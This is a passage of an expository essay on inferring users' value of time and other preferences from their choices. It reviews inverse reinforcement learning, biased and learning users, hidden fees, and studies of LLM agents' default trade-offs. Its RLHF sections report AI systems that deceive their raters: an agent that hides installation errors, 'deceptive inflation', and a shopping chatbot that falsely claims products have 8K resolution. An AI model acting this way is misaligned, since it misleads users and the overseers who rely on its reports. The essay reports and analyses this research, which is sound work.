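Most research on the user's mistakes starts from a few errors that psychologists have documented. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) models two of them, false beliefs and inconsistency over time. A simulated person walks around a small map looking for somewhere to eat. The analyst calculates how probable the observed route would be under each of many combinations of preferences, beliefs, impatience and random error.

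They modelled impatience as *hyperbolic discounting*, which divides the value of something *d* days away by 1 + *kd*, where a larger *k* means more impatience. A person who discounts this way might take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, but prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. On day 30, they would change their mind and take the $100. Exponential discounting, the usual assumption in economics and IRL, reduces value by the same percentage for each day of delay, so it never causes these reversals.

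In one test, a simulated person ate at a doughnut shop twice and at a vegetarian café once. A model that does not allow for inconsistent choices would infer that they prefer doughnuts. But on the way to the café they had taken a long detour around a doughnut shop, which makes sense for someone avoiding temptation. Evans and colleagues' model gave a probability of 0.59 that the person really preferred the café, and 54% of 50 human judges agreed. Both figures are close to 50%, which is within the margin of error on the judges' figure. The comparison also shows only that the model's inferences somewhat resemble people's, because a simulated person has no true preference for the judges to know.

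False beliefs could also explain the same detour. The person might have been heading to a noodle shop on the longer route without knowing it was closed. A similar mistake changes what we can infer from a flight purchase. Suppose the user misreads B's arrival time and thinks the journey takes nine hours instead of seven. B then appears to save one hour for $120, so choosing A shows only that they value an hour at less than $120. An analyst who assumes they read the screen correctly would put the limit at $40.

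Impatience can also distort a user's apparent value of time, because travellers often pay long before they fly. For example, a user might value an hour at $30 but divide the burden of a future journey by 1 + *m*/3, where *m* is the number of months until departure. Three months ahead, the hours count half as much, so the user behaves as if an hour were worth $15. If the options are B ($420, 7 hours) and C ($360, 10 hours), the break-even value is $20 an hour, so the user books C three months ahead but would book B the night before departure.

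If the analyst has only bookings made three months ahead, many explanations fit them. The user could value an hour at $15 and not discount, at $30 and discount as described, or at $45 and discount twice as steeply. Last-minute bookings would show the $30 if an hour were worth the same on both kinds of trip. But an hour may well be worth more on last-minute trips, because people who book the night before are often in a hurry, so a higher figure on those trips may have little to do with discounting.

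The difficulty grows when one decision leads to another. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) uses the example of a gym membership. Buying it takes away 1 unit of utility, exercising a day later takes away 16, and the benefit a day after that is worth 30. With hyperbolic discounting and *k* equal to 1, the plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1 at the start, so joining looks worthwhile. A day later, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so it no longer does. A *resolute* person joins and exercises anyway, a *naive* person joins but doesn't exercise, and a *sophisticated* person foresees this and never joins. The analyst has to decide which of these people the user resembles, as well as how steeply the user discounts.

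Skalse and Abate then assumed that the analyst knows all of this and has unlimited data. They proved that the behaviour can still leave the reward function too uncertain to work out what the same person should do under a different discounting rule. This is a problem for an agent that serves the user's informed preferences, because it may need to respect what the user cares about without copying their impatience.

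The result applies only when some choice affects later situations, as when the user decides whether to wait a week for a cheaper fare. It doesn't apply to a single comparison of A and B on one night, although the analyst must still correct that comparison for the time between paying and flying.

In *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rusu, Praturu and colleagues (2026) use "hyperbolic" to refer to a kind of curved geometry, not to discounting. In their model, a situation is more rewarding the closer its features lie to an ideal point, with distance measured in a curved space. This lets the effect of one feature depend on the level of another. They fitted the 15-parameter model to the paths of visitors in a museum gallery, where it predicted movements better than a neural network with 1,601 parameters. The test used only four visitors' paths, so the result is tentative.

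Their model suggests that a user's purchases might also look inconsistent because an hour bothers the user more when the ticket is already expensive. The user could then reject B at $40 per hour saved and pay $50 per hour on another trip without making a mistake. The user would have no single value of time, and a logit model with two fixed weights would treat the variation as error.

### Which wrong models do little harm

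Every model of a user's mistakes will be wrong somewhere, so it matters which errors in the model still leave the estimate correct. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) works this out for the standard models, assuming unlimited data. If the model allows no mistakes, any misspecification can make the estimate wrong. With the logit rule, the estimate still identifies the best option in each situation as long as the user chooses that option most often, whatever pattern the mistakes follow. For example, whether a user chooses A over B 55% or 90% of the time, the estimate correctly ranks A above B.

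The logit model fails when a bias makes the wrong option the most popular. Suppose the website preselects B, and a user who values an hour at $30 accepts it 60% of the time because changing it is a nuisance. The model will estimate that the user values an hour at more than $40. The retirement plan data in Beshears and colleagues' paper suggest that defaults can easily have this large an effect.

Finding the best flight on familiar menus is also easier than finding a value of time that works on new ones. Skalse and Abate found that the logit model can recover the full ranking of possible behaviours only if it is right about everything except the overall noise level, which must be the same in every situation. Suppose the $30 user takes extra care when $120 is at stake, so they choose A over B 76.9% of the time but still choose B over C 64.6% of the time. The log-odds of taking the slow flight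 are now 1.2 and −0.6, and the two earlier equations give a price weight of 0.03, a time weight of 0.8 and a value of time of $26.67 instead of $30.

The agent would still choose correctly from both of those menus. But if a new fast flight cost $84 more and saved three hours, the break-even would be $28 an hour, and the agent would book the slow flight, leaving the user $6 worse off. Uneven carelessness of this size would cause small losses like this one, but rarely an expensive mistake.

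Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion by measuring how far the inferred reward could be from the true one. They proved that very different reward functions can produce almost identical behaviour. For example, if users are very careless, with a price weight of 0.001, a $30 user takes A over B 50.75% of the time and a $50 user does so 49.25% of the time. An error of 1.5 percentage points in the model of the user's mistakes could lead the agent to confuse the two.

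According to their analysis, a slightly wrong discount rate can cause even larger errors. In the potential-based adjustment described earlier, the *h* units added for waiting and later taken away cancel only if the analyst has the discount rate right. If the analyst assumes no discounting but the user discounts by 1% a week, 1% of *h* is left over. With *h* at 10,000, that is 100 units, or $5,000 at a price weight of 0.02, which would be far larger than any difference between the flights. A wrong assumption about how events unfold, such as the chance that B's fare will drop, causes the same kind of problem. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that both problems should affect most models of behaviour.

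These are worst cases, and they depend on allowing very strange reward functions, such as one in which a traveller gets $5,000 worth of pleasure from looking at fares again next week. Skalse and Abate note in both of their papers on misspecification that restricting the possible rewards may remove some of the bad results, provided the true reward is still allowed. The formula with one weight for price and one for hours is a severe restriction. It protects the analyst from absurd answers, but it also excludes a user who dislikes waiting or cares about the airline.

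Hong and Bhatia (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They too constructed small biases that caused arbitrarily large errors, but they found conditions under which the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model of the person. Skalse and Abate object that those conditions include a unique best-fitting reward function, which most real problems lack, and a technical property that Hong and Bhatia leave largely unexamined. The optimistic result is probably the better guide for choices between flights, because there is usually a unique best fit when the model has only two weights and the menus vary price and time separately.

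Analysts can also be wrong about which options the user considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) describes a shopper who buys a product in flashy packaging because they were effectively unable to judge the cheaper one on its merits. A robot that doesn't realise this will infer that the shopper likes the packaging. Some such mistakes are mild, but in the extreme case the robot takes the shopper's choice for the worst one possible, and its estimate moves towards the opposite of the true reward. On a travel site, flight A might be on the second page of results. If the user never looked there and bought B over a $500 flight of the same length, the purchase is no evidence of whether their time is worth $40 an hour. An analyst who assumes they saw A will infer that their time is worth more than that.

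### When a bias reveals more than good judgement

Mistakes can also help the analyst. Perfectly rational users with values of time of $5, $20 and $39 all choose A over B every time, so their purchases from that menu are identical. If they instead follow the logit rule and the analyst knows that the price weight is 0.02, the $20 user takes A 76.9% of the time and the $39 user 51.5%, so the analyst could tell them apart with a long enough record. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) proves that in a setting like this, with one situation and two actions, rational choices can reveal nothing about the reward while logit choices reveal everything. The proof requires the analyst to know how noisy the person's choices are. Without that knowledge, the percentage from a single menu fits many values of time.

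Chan and colleagues also simulated people with eight kinds of irrationality, including optimism, short-sightedness and hyperbolic discounting. They used simulations because researchers can't observe a real person's reward function to check what they inferred. In 20 randomly generated decision problems, every irrationality except the one based on loss aversion led, at some strength, to better inference than perfect rationality did, given enough data and a correct model. In a driving simulation, a far-sighted driver merged between two cars regardless of how much they wanted speed, so the researchers learned almost nothing about which of four reward functions the driver had. A short-sighted driver who badly wanted speed swerved off the road to overtake, which halved the researchers' uncertainty.

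The same is true of the impatient traveller. A user who values an hour at $30 and makes no mistakes always chooses B over C, so the analyst learns only that an hour is worth more than $20 to them. A user with the same value of time who discounts future hours switches from B to C when departure is more than a month and a half away. If the analyst knows the discounting formula, they can calculate the value of time exactly from that switching point, as 20 × (1 + 1.5/3) = $30. Because of the bias, the analyst in effect sees how the user responds to many different break-even values from a single menu.

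If the analyst treats this user as careless, the estimate is much worse. Suppose the bookings are spread evenly between the day of departure and three months before it. The user then chooses B and C equally often, which the analyst would read as indifference, implying a value of $20. That is further from $30 than the FAA's average of $36.10. Chan and colleagues likewise found in simulations that fitting the logit rule to someone with a systematic bias could give worse answers than ignoring the behaviour and keeping the prior.

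The model of the bias doesn't have to be perfect. In many of Chan and colleagues' simulations, an analyst who assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength still did much better than one who assumed logit noise. In the flight example, an analyst who divided by 1 + *m*/4 instead of 1 + *m*/3 would estimate $27.50. Learning the bias from behaviour, without assuming its type, has been less successful so far. Chan and colleagues mention that Shah and colleagues tried this and found very limited benefit over the logit rule. Shah and colleagues blamed the fragility of their neural network.

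It seems sensible to add a specific bias to the model when there is independent evidence for it, such as bookings that shift with the departure date across many users. Adding biases freely until the model fits would bring back Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, because a flexible enough planner can explain any purchase under any value of time.

### Users who are still learning what they like

All the models so far assume that the user already knows how much they dislike a long journey, but someone who has never sat through a six-hour layover may not know yet. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) studies what an observer can infer about a person who is discovering their own preferences while making choices. The observer sees the choices but not how much the person enjoyed the results.

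They considered two kinds of learner. One, the *no-regret learner*, may choose badly at first, but their average regret per choice shrinks towards zero as they make more choices. The observer can do almost as well by copying the learner's latest choice, so if the user has settled on A, the agent should book A.

The observer cannot recover the size of the preference, however long the record is. The proof uses a learner who picks the same option every time. Suppose the user books A from this menu on every trip. They have no regret whether an hour is worth $39 to them or nothing. An agent that copied them would do well on this menu, but it must handle new fares every week, and it would have no basis for choosing if B's price fell to $380, where the break-even value of an hour is about $27.

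The second kind of learner keeps making random mistakes because they choose by the logit rule at every stage, even as their estimate of each option's reward approaches the truth. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that the observer can recover the sizes of this learner's rewards by counting how often they choose each option and inverting the logit formula. The observer must know the noise level and fix an arbitrary zero point, and the learner must have tried every option at least once.

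With accurate rewards for enough menus, the analyst could work out the price and time weights as before. The rewards also show which flight is best if the record is long enough and the flights are not tied. The paper's separate guarantees about matching the learner's best choices and choice probabilities are conjectures. As in Chan and colleagues' work, the user who never stops making mistakes is more informative, because occasional purchases of B show how close B comes to being worth its price.

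Abdel Sadek and colleagues' guarantees apply to long records, and early purchases can bias the estimate for a long time. Suppose the user at first underestimates how unpleasant long journeys are and chooses as if saving an hour were worth $15, then learns and chooses as if it were worth $30. If the analyst pools equal numbers of early and late purchases from the two menus, the logit estimate will be about $22.50. The agent would then refuse to pay $25 to save an hour, even though the user has learned that an hour is worth more than that. Dropping the early trips would fix the estimate, but someone who flies long-haul twice a year would need several years to replace them.

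## Allowing for consequences that someone did not see

So far everyone has known the full price and duration of both flights. Now suppose flight A charges $50 for a suitcase, and the user is taking one. With time valued at $30 an hour, the total for A is now $650 in money and time, while the total for B is still $630, so B is now the better flight. B's price is only $70 higher than A's and it saves three hours, so the break-even value of time has fallen from $40 to $23.33 an hour.

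The inference we can draw from the booking depends on who knew about the fee. The table is based on the assumptions that the $30 user makes no random mistakes and that an analyst who knows about the fee thinks the user knew too.

| Who knew | User books | Analyst concludes that an hour is worth | The booking really shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| User only | B | more than $40 | more than $23.33 |
| User and analyst | B | more than $23.33 | more than $23.33 |
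| Nobody | A | less than $40 | less than $40 |
| Analyst only | A | less than $23.33 | less than $40 |

When nobody knew the actual prices, the analyst estimates the user's trade-off correctly, because the user was comparing $300 with $420. But an agent that copies the booking on the next trip will repeat a $20 mistake. When only the analyst knew the actual prices, the fuller record leads to a worse estimate. The analyst therefore needs the prices the user had in mind to work out what the user wants, and the actual prices to pick the next flight.

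An agent may also have more information than both of them. Suppose it reads the fare rules, finds the fee and correctly books B. If its log stores only the fare and the duration, anyone who reads the log later will conclude that an hour is worth more than $40 to this user. The agent could draw the same wrong conclusion from its own log. On the next trip without a suitcase, it would then pay $120 to save three hours that are worth only $90 to the user.

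### When the missing attribute follows price or duration

Rawat and Rust describe a version of the logit rule in which influences hidden from the analyst average zero for every option. That might be true of a passing mood, but not of a fee charged on every slow flight.

Suppose flight C, the $360 alternative in the other menu, also charges $50 for the suitcase. The user who values time at $30 an hour knows about the fee and now chooses A over B 40.1% of the time and C over B 16.8% of the time. An analyst who knows only the advertised fares estimates the price weight correctly at 0.02 but gets a time weight of 0.933, which is too high. The estimated value of time is then $46.67 an hour. The extra $16.67 is the $50 fee divided by three hours.

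The $46.67 figure would still work as long as every slow flight carried the fee. An agent using it would pay up to $140 more in advertised fares to save three hours, which is what the user would pay to save three hours and a $50 fee. But if the user travels with only hand luggage and so doesn't owe the fee, the agent might pay $140 to save three hours that are worth $90 to the user.

Economists call this *omitted-variable bias*, and it can make the estimate too high or too low. A short journey may depend on a 40-minute connection that the user could easily miss. If the user would pay $30 to avoid that risk, they will pay only $60 more for this journey to save three hours, and the analyst will estimate $20 an hour. More expensive fares tend to have better refund terms. If every extra dollar of fare also buys refund rights worth 25 cents to the user, they will seem less bothered by price than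 they are, and the estimate will rise to $40 an hour. Loss of privacy could have the same effect if the cheapest fares require an account that shares the traveller's data, because a user who pays more to avoid the account will also seem less bothered by price.

The obvious remedy is to record the missing attribute and give it its own weight, provided the menus vary it separately from price and time. When they can't observe the attribute, economists sometimes use a *control function*. Guerrero, Avogadro and Ramos (2025), in *Control Function Approach for Addressing Endogeneity in Transport Models*, applied one to survey data on people travelling between London and Amsterdam by air or high-speed rail. They first predicted each fare from fares in similar markets and the price of oil or electricity, which should affect the traveller's choice only through the fare. They then added the unexplained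 part of the fare to the choice model as an extra variable, to account for unobserved qualities that varied with the fare.

Higher oil prices serve the same purpose here as the habitually expensive drivers in the Prague taxi study, because they raise air fares without making tickets more refundable. Guerrero and colleagues found that fares were correlated with unobserved influences on people's choices, and that correcting for this made the model fit those choices better. They found no such correlation for service frequency.

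This approach is less promising for one traveller choosing between two flights. Oil prices would probably move both fares by similar amounts, and one person's record contains few choices. The approach also corrects the price weight, but the baggage fee distorted the time weight, so the analyst would need something that changed the duration of flights without changing their fees. Even Guerrero and colleagues say that valid variables of this kind are hard to find.

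The missing fact may be about the user rather than the flight. A traveller going to a funeral may search only for departures tomorrow and care less than usual about price. An analyst who doesn't know about the funeral may conclude that booking late makes people careless with money. *Preference learning* trains AI systems on people's choices between possible answers. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) warns that a person's expertise can similarly affect both the texts in the record and the person's choices between them.

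### How much would have to be missing?

An analyst who can't find the missing attribute can still ask how large it would have to be to explain the choices. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of doctors who choose between two treatments. The doctors give the first to the quarter of patients with low blood pressure and the second to everyone else. If the dataset leaves out blood pressure, an analyst using ordinary IRL may conclude that the second treatment is better and that the doctors choose wrongly 25% of the time. An equally good explanation is that every decision was right and the dataset omits the reason for the doctors' choices.

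The method assumes that the doctors were right or nearly right. It first fits a single reward function to the recorded data. Then it holds that function fixed and looks for the smallest adjustments, separate for each patient, that would make the remaining decisions look sensible. The total size of the adjustments measures how much information may be missing, but it doesn't show what that information was.

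Suppose a user's other purchases have shown that an hour is worth $30 to them, and they now book B. On the recorded figures, A costs them $600 and B costs $630, so A must have an unrecorded drawback worth at least $30. A's $50 baggage fee is consistent with that. An agent that worked this out could look for a fee before changing its estimate of what an hour is worth to the user.

Benac and colleagues tested the method by hiding information from it. In a simulator of cancer treatment, the average adjustment grew from 0.54 to 0.91 to 1.65 as they removed more of the record. With real data on low blood pressure in intensive care, the average was 13.66 when the model used only elapsed time and 5.63 when it used all the recorded variables. Adding variables that did little to predict treatment to the time-only model hardly changed its average, so the adjustment does not simply reflect the number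 of variables.

The method's main assumption is easier to accept for intensive-care doctors than for someone buying a plane ticket late at night. If the buyer was simply careless, the method would wrongly attribute the mistake to missing information. It would also miss a fee that applied to every slow flight, because the first step would include the fee in the time weight, leaving nothing to adjust.

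### Beliefs and preferences

Often nobody knows for certain what an option will cost. The user may have a vague memory that this airline charges for suitcases. If they put the probability of the $50 fee at *q*, the expected price difference between the flights is 120 − 50*q* dollars, and the break-even value of time is

(120 − 50*q*) ÷ 3

This gives $40 for a user who is sure there is no fee, $30 for one who thinks a fee is 60% likely, and $23.33 for one who is certain of it. So a user who values an hour at $25 and is 95% sure of the fee will book B, and so will a user who values an hour at $35 and thinks the fee is 40% likely. As with Evans and colleagues' diner and the closed noodle shop, the analyst can't infer the user's preference without knowing or assuming something about what the user believed. Attitudes to risk add another unknown, since a user who hates surprises might book B even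 if they thought the fee unlikely.

One way to deal with this is to measure the beliefs first. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, did so with four language models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, in the role of the decision-maker. The models worked on medical cases involving heart disease, diabetes, and fever or crying in children. The procedure has three steps:

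1. Give the model the facts of a case and ask for the probability that the patient has the condition.
2. Ask separately for a decision, which can be to diagnose the condition, to rule it out or to defer.
3. Fit a logit model that treats the stated probabilities as the model's beliefs and finds the costs of a false alarm, a missed illness and a deferral that best explain the decisions.

As with price and time weights, only the ratios between the penalties for different outcomes are meaningful. Leaving deferral aside, suppose the model diagnoses a patient as ill. If it assigns illness a 50% probability, the decision shows only that it treats a missed illness as at least as bad as a false alarm. At 10%, the same decision implies that it treats a missed illness as at least nine times as bad. An analyst who guessed the probability could therefore infer almost any ratio.

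Combined with the stated probabilities, the fitted costs described the models' behaviour fairly well, matching 61% to 82% of the decisions, depending on the model. When Yamin and colleagues asked the models directly what costs they were using, the answers matched only 24% to 60%. The results did not depend on precise probabilities. Random errors that shifted them by about 10% changed the typical cost ratio by at most 2.5%.

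That robustness may not hold when the errors all go the same way. If a traveller always underestimates the chance of a fee, putting it at 10% when the analyst assumes 50%, the analyst will calculate a break-even of $31.67 instead of $38.33, and a longer record won't average the error out.

Yamin and colleagues then gave the models the true probabilities. They predicted the improvement by substituting these probabilities and keeping the old costs, which assumes that the information changes only a model's beliefs. These predictions had a correlation of −0.26 with the actual improvements. When the researchers also re-estimated the costs, the correlation rose to 0.75. The models had become more decisive when given explicit probabilities, as if the cost of deferring had risen.

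They had more success when they told the models which costs to use. Predictions that assumed the models adopted exactly those costs correlated at 0.56 with the actual results, while predictions based on the costs the models did adopt correlated at 0.91. The models usually moved towards the requested costs, but many stopped short, some overshot and a few moved away from them.

The procedure is awkward to use with a human user. A researcher can ask a language model for a probability in one conversation and a decision in another, so that the question doesn't affect the decision. A traveller asked about baggage fees will remember the question, and may well check the fee. An agent could ask after the purchase, but by then the user may have seen the fee and misremember what they expected. It could also ask only on some trips, and use the answers to estimate what the user usually expects. If the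 user says they thought the fee was 40% likely and they booked B, their time is worth more than $33.33 an hour.

### Fees that appear at the checkout

In the table at the start of this section, the user either knew about a consequence or didn't. But a website may disclose a fee after the user has more or less decided. In *Price Salience and Product Choice*, Blake, Moshary and colleagues (2020) analysed an experiment on StubHub, a ticket resale site. For ten days in August 2015, StubHub showed half of its American visitors the full price from the beginning, and showed the other half prices without the buyer's fee of about 15% until checkout.

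Both groups knew the full price before they paid, but the visitors who saw the fee late were 14.1% more likely to buy and spent about 21% more overall. They also chose better seats. Among buyers, those who saw the fee late spent 5.4% more on average, even though showing the fee late had presumably drawn in some people who wanted cheaper tickets.

Showing the fee late did put many people off. Of the people who reached the last page, only 18.5% of those who first saw the fee there completed the purchase, compared with 33.4% of those who had known about it all along. But more people reached that page when the fee was shown late. Experience helped only a little, since showing the fee late still raised spending by 15% among visitors who had been to the site at least ten times.

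An analyst who relies on the final price in the database can misjudge how much a user values time. Suppose the $30 user picks A at $300, learns about the baggage fee at the checkout and pays $350. Based on the final prices, the purchase implies that the user values an hour at less than $23.33, rather than $30. The user probably kept A because comparing the flights again seemed like more than $20 worth of trouble. Blake and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for StubHub, along with buyers' reluctance to give up a ticket that already felt like their own.

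Showing fees late does not always have this effect. Blake and colleagues discuss a study by Dertwinkel-Kalt and colleagues of more than 34,000 customers of a German cinema that did not show its surcharge for 3D films until checkout. More customers started a purchase, but more of them then dropped out, and total sales stayed about the same. The reason may be that a film showing gives customers less to compare than a stadium full of differently priced seats. If so, choosing a flight is more like buying a ticket on StubHub.

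An earlier StubHub experiment, run in 2012, supports the main result. The site showed full prices from the start for 33 of 99 football matches, and people were about 12% less likely to buy tickets to those matches. Chance could explain that difference, but those who did buy also chose tickets noticeably lower in the price range.

Neither StubHub experiment shows which group made better choices by its own standards. People who bought after seeing the fee late were 3.3% less likely to abandon the site over the following year. This doesn't look like widespread regret, though Blake and colleagues caution that buying a ticket also teaches people other things about StubHub, such as whether it is reliable. The experiments do show that the same people would appear to weigh price differently depending on when the site mentioned the fee. An analyst should therefore record each price and when the user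 saw it.

### Feedback from people who see part of the result

Users can also rate what an agent did for them, but only the part they see. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses how RLHF works when those people see only part of the result. In one example, an AI installs software and can hide the error messages. A person who reads the log and finds no errors may well give a failed installation a good rating.

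A travel agent trained on ratings could learn the same behavior without intending to cheat. Suppose users rate each booking when the receipt arrives, days before they learn about the suitcase fee at the airport. If they don't suspect a fee, A seems to cost them $600 and B $630. The agent gets better ratings for A and learns to book it, although users end up $20 worse off. Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*, where an AI makes its results look better than they are.

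Suspicious users create the opposite problem. Suppose A has no baggage fee, but users are 90% sure that it does, so it seems to cost them $645. If the airline also sells A with "bag included" printed on the ticket for another $25, that version seems to cost $625 and gets the best ratings, so the agent learns to waste $25 on reassurance. Lang and colleagues call this *overjustification*. They compare it to a doctoral student who spends the weekly meeting proving that last week's work was done, leaving no time to plan the next step.

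They proved that when looking best and being best require different behaviour, an AI trained to look best will show at least one of these two faults. The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the person judging them.

Knowing exactly what people believed would not always solve the problem. Suppose a discount site sells travellers' data half the time, and users know the odds but can't tell which bookings were affected. Their ratings reflect the average of the two possibilities, so the analyst can't work out from any number of ratings how much users would mind a sale they knew about. A hidden $50 baggage fee is easier to handle, because the price weight already shows how much losing $50 matters to users. For privacy, the analyst would need another comparison, such as ratings of a site that never sells data.

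Lang and colleagues also found that when the feedback contains enough information, a small error in the analyst's account of people's beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred values. In four small tests with simulated people, ordinary RLHF never learned the best behaviour, while a version that allowed for what the people could see learned it in three. The researchers attributed one of those three successes to luck.

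### Judging after the consequences

If people rate inaccurately because they can't foresee what will happen, they could rate afterwards. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 200 people who shopped with a chatbot's help. Each participant had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and had to ask the chatbot about the products because the shop's list hid their features. Participants decided whether to buy and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

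The researchers trained one version of the chatbot on immediate ratings and another on ratings given in hindsight. In the table, true utility is −1 for buying a product that failed the requirement and 0 for buying nothing. For buying a suitable product, it is the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid, so the best possible score is 1.

| Result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
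|---|---|---|
| First rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |

Participants who used the chatbot trained on immediate ratings would, on average, have been better off buying nothing. It had learned to exaggerate, for instance by falsely claiming that products had 8K resolution. Yet the two chatbots look equally good on the first rating alone.

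A language model played the customer during training, so no real shoppers were involved. A simulation determined whether the purchase met the customer's needs, and the simulated customer rated the chatbot after learning the outcome. Liang and colleagues argue that the simulation need not be perfectly accurate, because its outcomes don't depend on how the chatbot describes the product, so the chatbot gains nothing by raising false hopes.

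The human experiment was simpler than most travel choices. The researchers gave participants a single requirement, which a product either met or did not. Participants who bought nothing learned nothing new. A traveller is partly in the same position, because someone who flies A finds out about the fee and the layover but not what B would have been like.

Users can also give a good decision a bad rating because it turned out badly. Suppose an itinerary saves $40 but carries a 10% chance of a missed connection and an eight-hour delay. If the user values time at $30 an hour, the expected loss is $24, which is less than the saving, so the itinerary is a good choice. The user will still give an angry rating to the one trip in ten that goes wrong. If the agent learns from that rating alone, it will start paying too much to avoid connections. It would do better to average over many trips, or to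 ask whether the user would take the same chance again.

### Which remedy for which consequence

When the agent already knows about a cost, the best remedy is to disclose it before the user chooses. If the search page lists A at $350, the $30 user books B and saves $20, and the analyst correctly concludes that this user values an hour at more than $23.33. The StubHub results suggest that the agent has to show the full price from the start. But disclosure doesn't help with old records, and listing every conceivable drawback of every flight would waste the time the agent is supposed to save.

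To weigh a risk such as a missed connection, the user needs to know how likely it is. The agent can provide a probability, but Yamin and colleagues' results are a reason to re-estimate the user's weights afterwards, since these may have changed along with the user's beliefs. People may respond differently from language models, so the experiment would be worth repeating with travellers.

Later ratings are most useful for consequences that nobody thought to mention. But they arrive slowly, and people may not bother to give them, so an agent might ask for ratings of only a few trips and show the user a full account of what each one cost. Lang and colleagues mention a similar compromise, in which a few judgements based on complete information, which are harder to get, supplement many easier ones.

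The agent can even learn from the original mistake by asking a well-chosen question. Suppose the user booked A without knowing about the fee, which shows that an hour is worth less than $40 to them. After the trip, the agent asks which flight they would have chosen had they known that the suitcase cost $50. If they answer B, an hour is worth more than $23.33 to them. The choice is hypothetical, and annoyance at the airline may have influenced the answer. But the agent now has a range of $23.33 to $40 from a single trip, and that range contains the true figure of $30.

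## Measuring the trade-offs an AI agent makes by default

Few people will want to answer questions after every trip. If a user asks only for a flight to Washington, the agent still has to pick A or B, and its choices over many menus imply some value of time, even if nobody intended one. A researcher can estimate this default with the same logit rule that analysts use for people. In some ways this is easier with an agent, because it can choose from thousands of menus in a day. The researcher also writes the menus, and so can vary price independently of everything else and knows exactly what the agent saw.

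### Which hotel the agent books

The broadest test of this kind, *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026), gave 28 language models from eight companies the same 3,600 hotel-booking tasks. Half the tasks offered two hotels and half offered three. The options came from 179 real hotels in New York City, and each time a hotel appeared, it had a new price from its usual range and a slightly different review score. The models had to choose a hotel for one night and answer with a single letter. The prompt didn't include a budget or the guest's preferences.

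In one task, a three-star hotel cost $148 a night and had a review score of 8.0 out of 10, while a four-star hotel cost $281 and scored 8.2. GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 booked the cheaper hotel, and Phi-4 Mini and DeepSeek-R1 7B booked the more expensive one. Neither choice is wrong, because the prompt does not say how to weigh price against quality.

Kireyev ran every task a second time with the options in a different order. An AI model that always takes the first of two options then picks each hotel exactly half the time, so the effect of order isn't mistaken for a preference for either hotel. The logit model relates each choice between two hotels to their differences in price, review score, stars and other features, and includes a constant for the advantage of coming first.

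Kireyev calculated the dollar value of quality to a model by dividing the weight on the review score by the weight on price, as with the value of time. The main version of the formula uses the logarithm of the price, so an extra $25 on a $250 room matters as much as an extra $50 on a $500 room, and the ratio is a share of the price. In one batch of tasks, for example, Gemma2 9B had a review weight of 1.56 and a price weight of −5.56. Ignoring the minus sign, the ratio is 0.28, so one more review point was worth 28% of the price, or $70 on a $250 room.

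The table shows six of the 20 models whose weights were precise enough to divide.

| Model | Price weight | Value of one review point on a $250 room |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma2 9B | −5.71 | $68 |
| GPT-5.4 | −7.02 | $107 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −4.75 | $139 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | −4.56 | $222 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | −2.47 | $500 |
| Phi-4 Mini | −0.76 | $1,071 |

The highest value is about 16 times the lowest, with a margin of error from 12 to 24 times. The ratio rises to 31 if a dollar counts the same at every room price. On the two-hotel tasks, GPT-5.4 booked rooms at an average of $247 a night and Phi-4 Mini at $393. A guest who never mentioned money would therefore pay an average of $146 more per night, from identical listings, if Phi-4 Mini ran the agent instead of GPT-5.4.

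Neither a model's maker nor its general ability predicted this trade-off. GPT-5.4 Nano, the smallest of its family, valued a review point almost five times as much as the full GPT-5.4 did. More capable models chose more consistently, but consistency doesn't affect the ratio.

Five of the 28 models, all small, mostly ignored the hotels' details and chose whichever hotel came first between 88% and 100% of the time. They were Llama 3.2 1B, Mistral 7B, Qwen3 0.6B, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B. An agent using one of these models would look extremely thrifty on a travel site that lists the cheapest flight first, but would appear to care only about time if the site sorted by duration.

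Every model in the table paid more for quality than people seem to. Kireyev converted several published studies to the same scale and found that one review point on a $250 room is worth between nothing and about $61 to people, compared with $269 for the median model. However, those studies measured different things from PriceBench, and Kireyev has not yet given people the same tasks.

In February, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) made a closer comparison in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* They had three models choose between rooms described by the same features that an earlier study of human guests had used for a Hong Kong hotel. The models' choices put a higher value on some features than the guests' choices did, and a lower value on others. They implied a value of HK$849 to HK$1,874 for access to the hotel's club, compared with HK$437 for the guests, and at most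 HK$511 for a harbour view, compared with HK$771. The values for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the newest of the three models, were closest to the guests' on five of the six features.

Both studies measure how agents trade price against quality. Their menus contained nothing like travel time, so we can't infer from them which flight an agent would book for the traveller to Washington.

### What the agent accepts for an hour's delay

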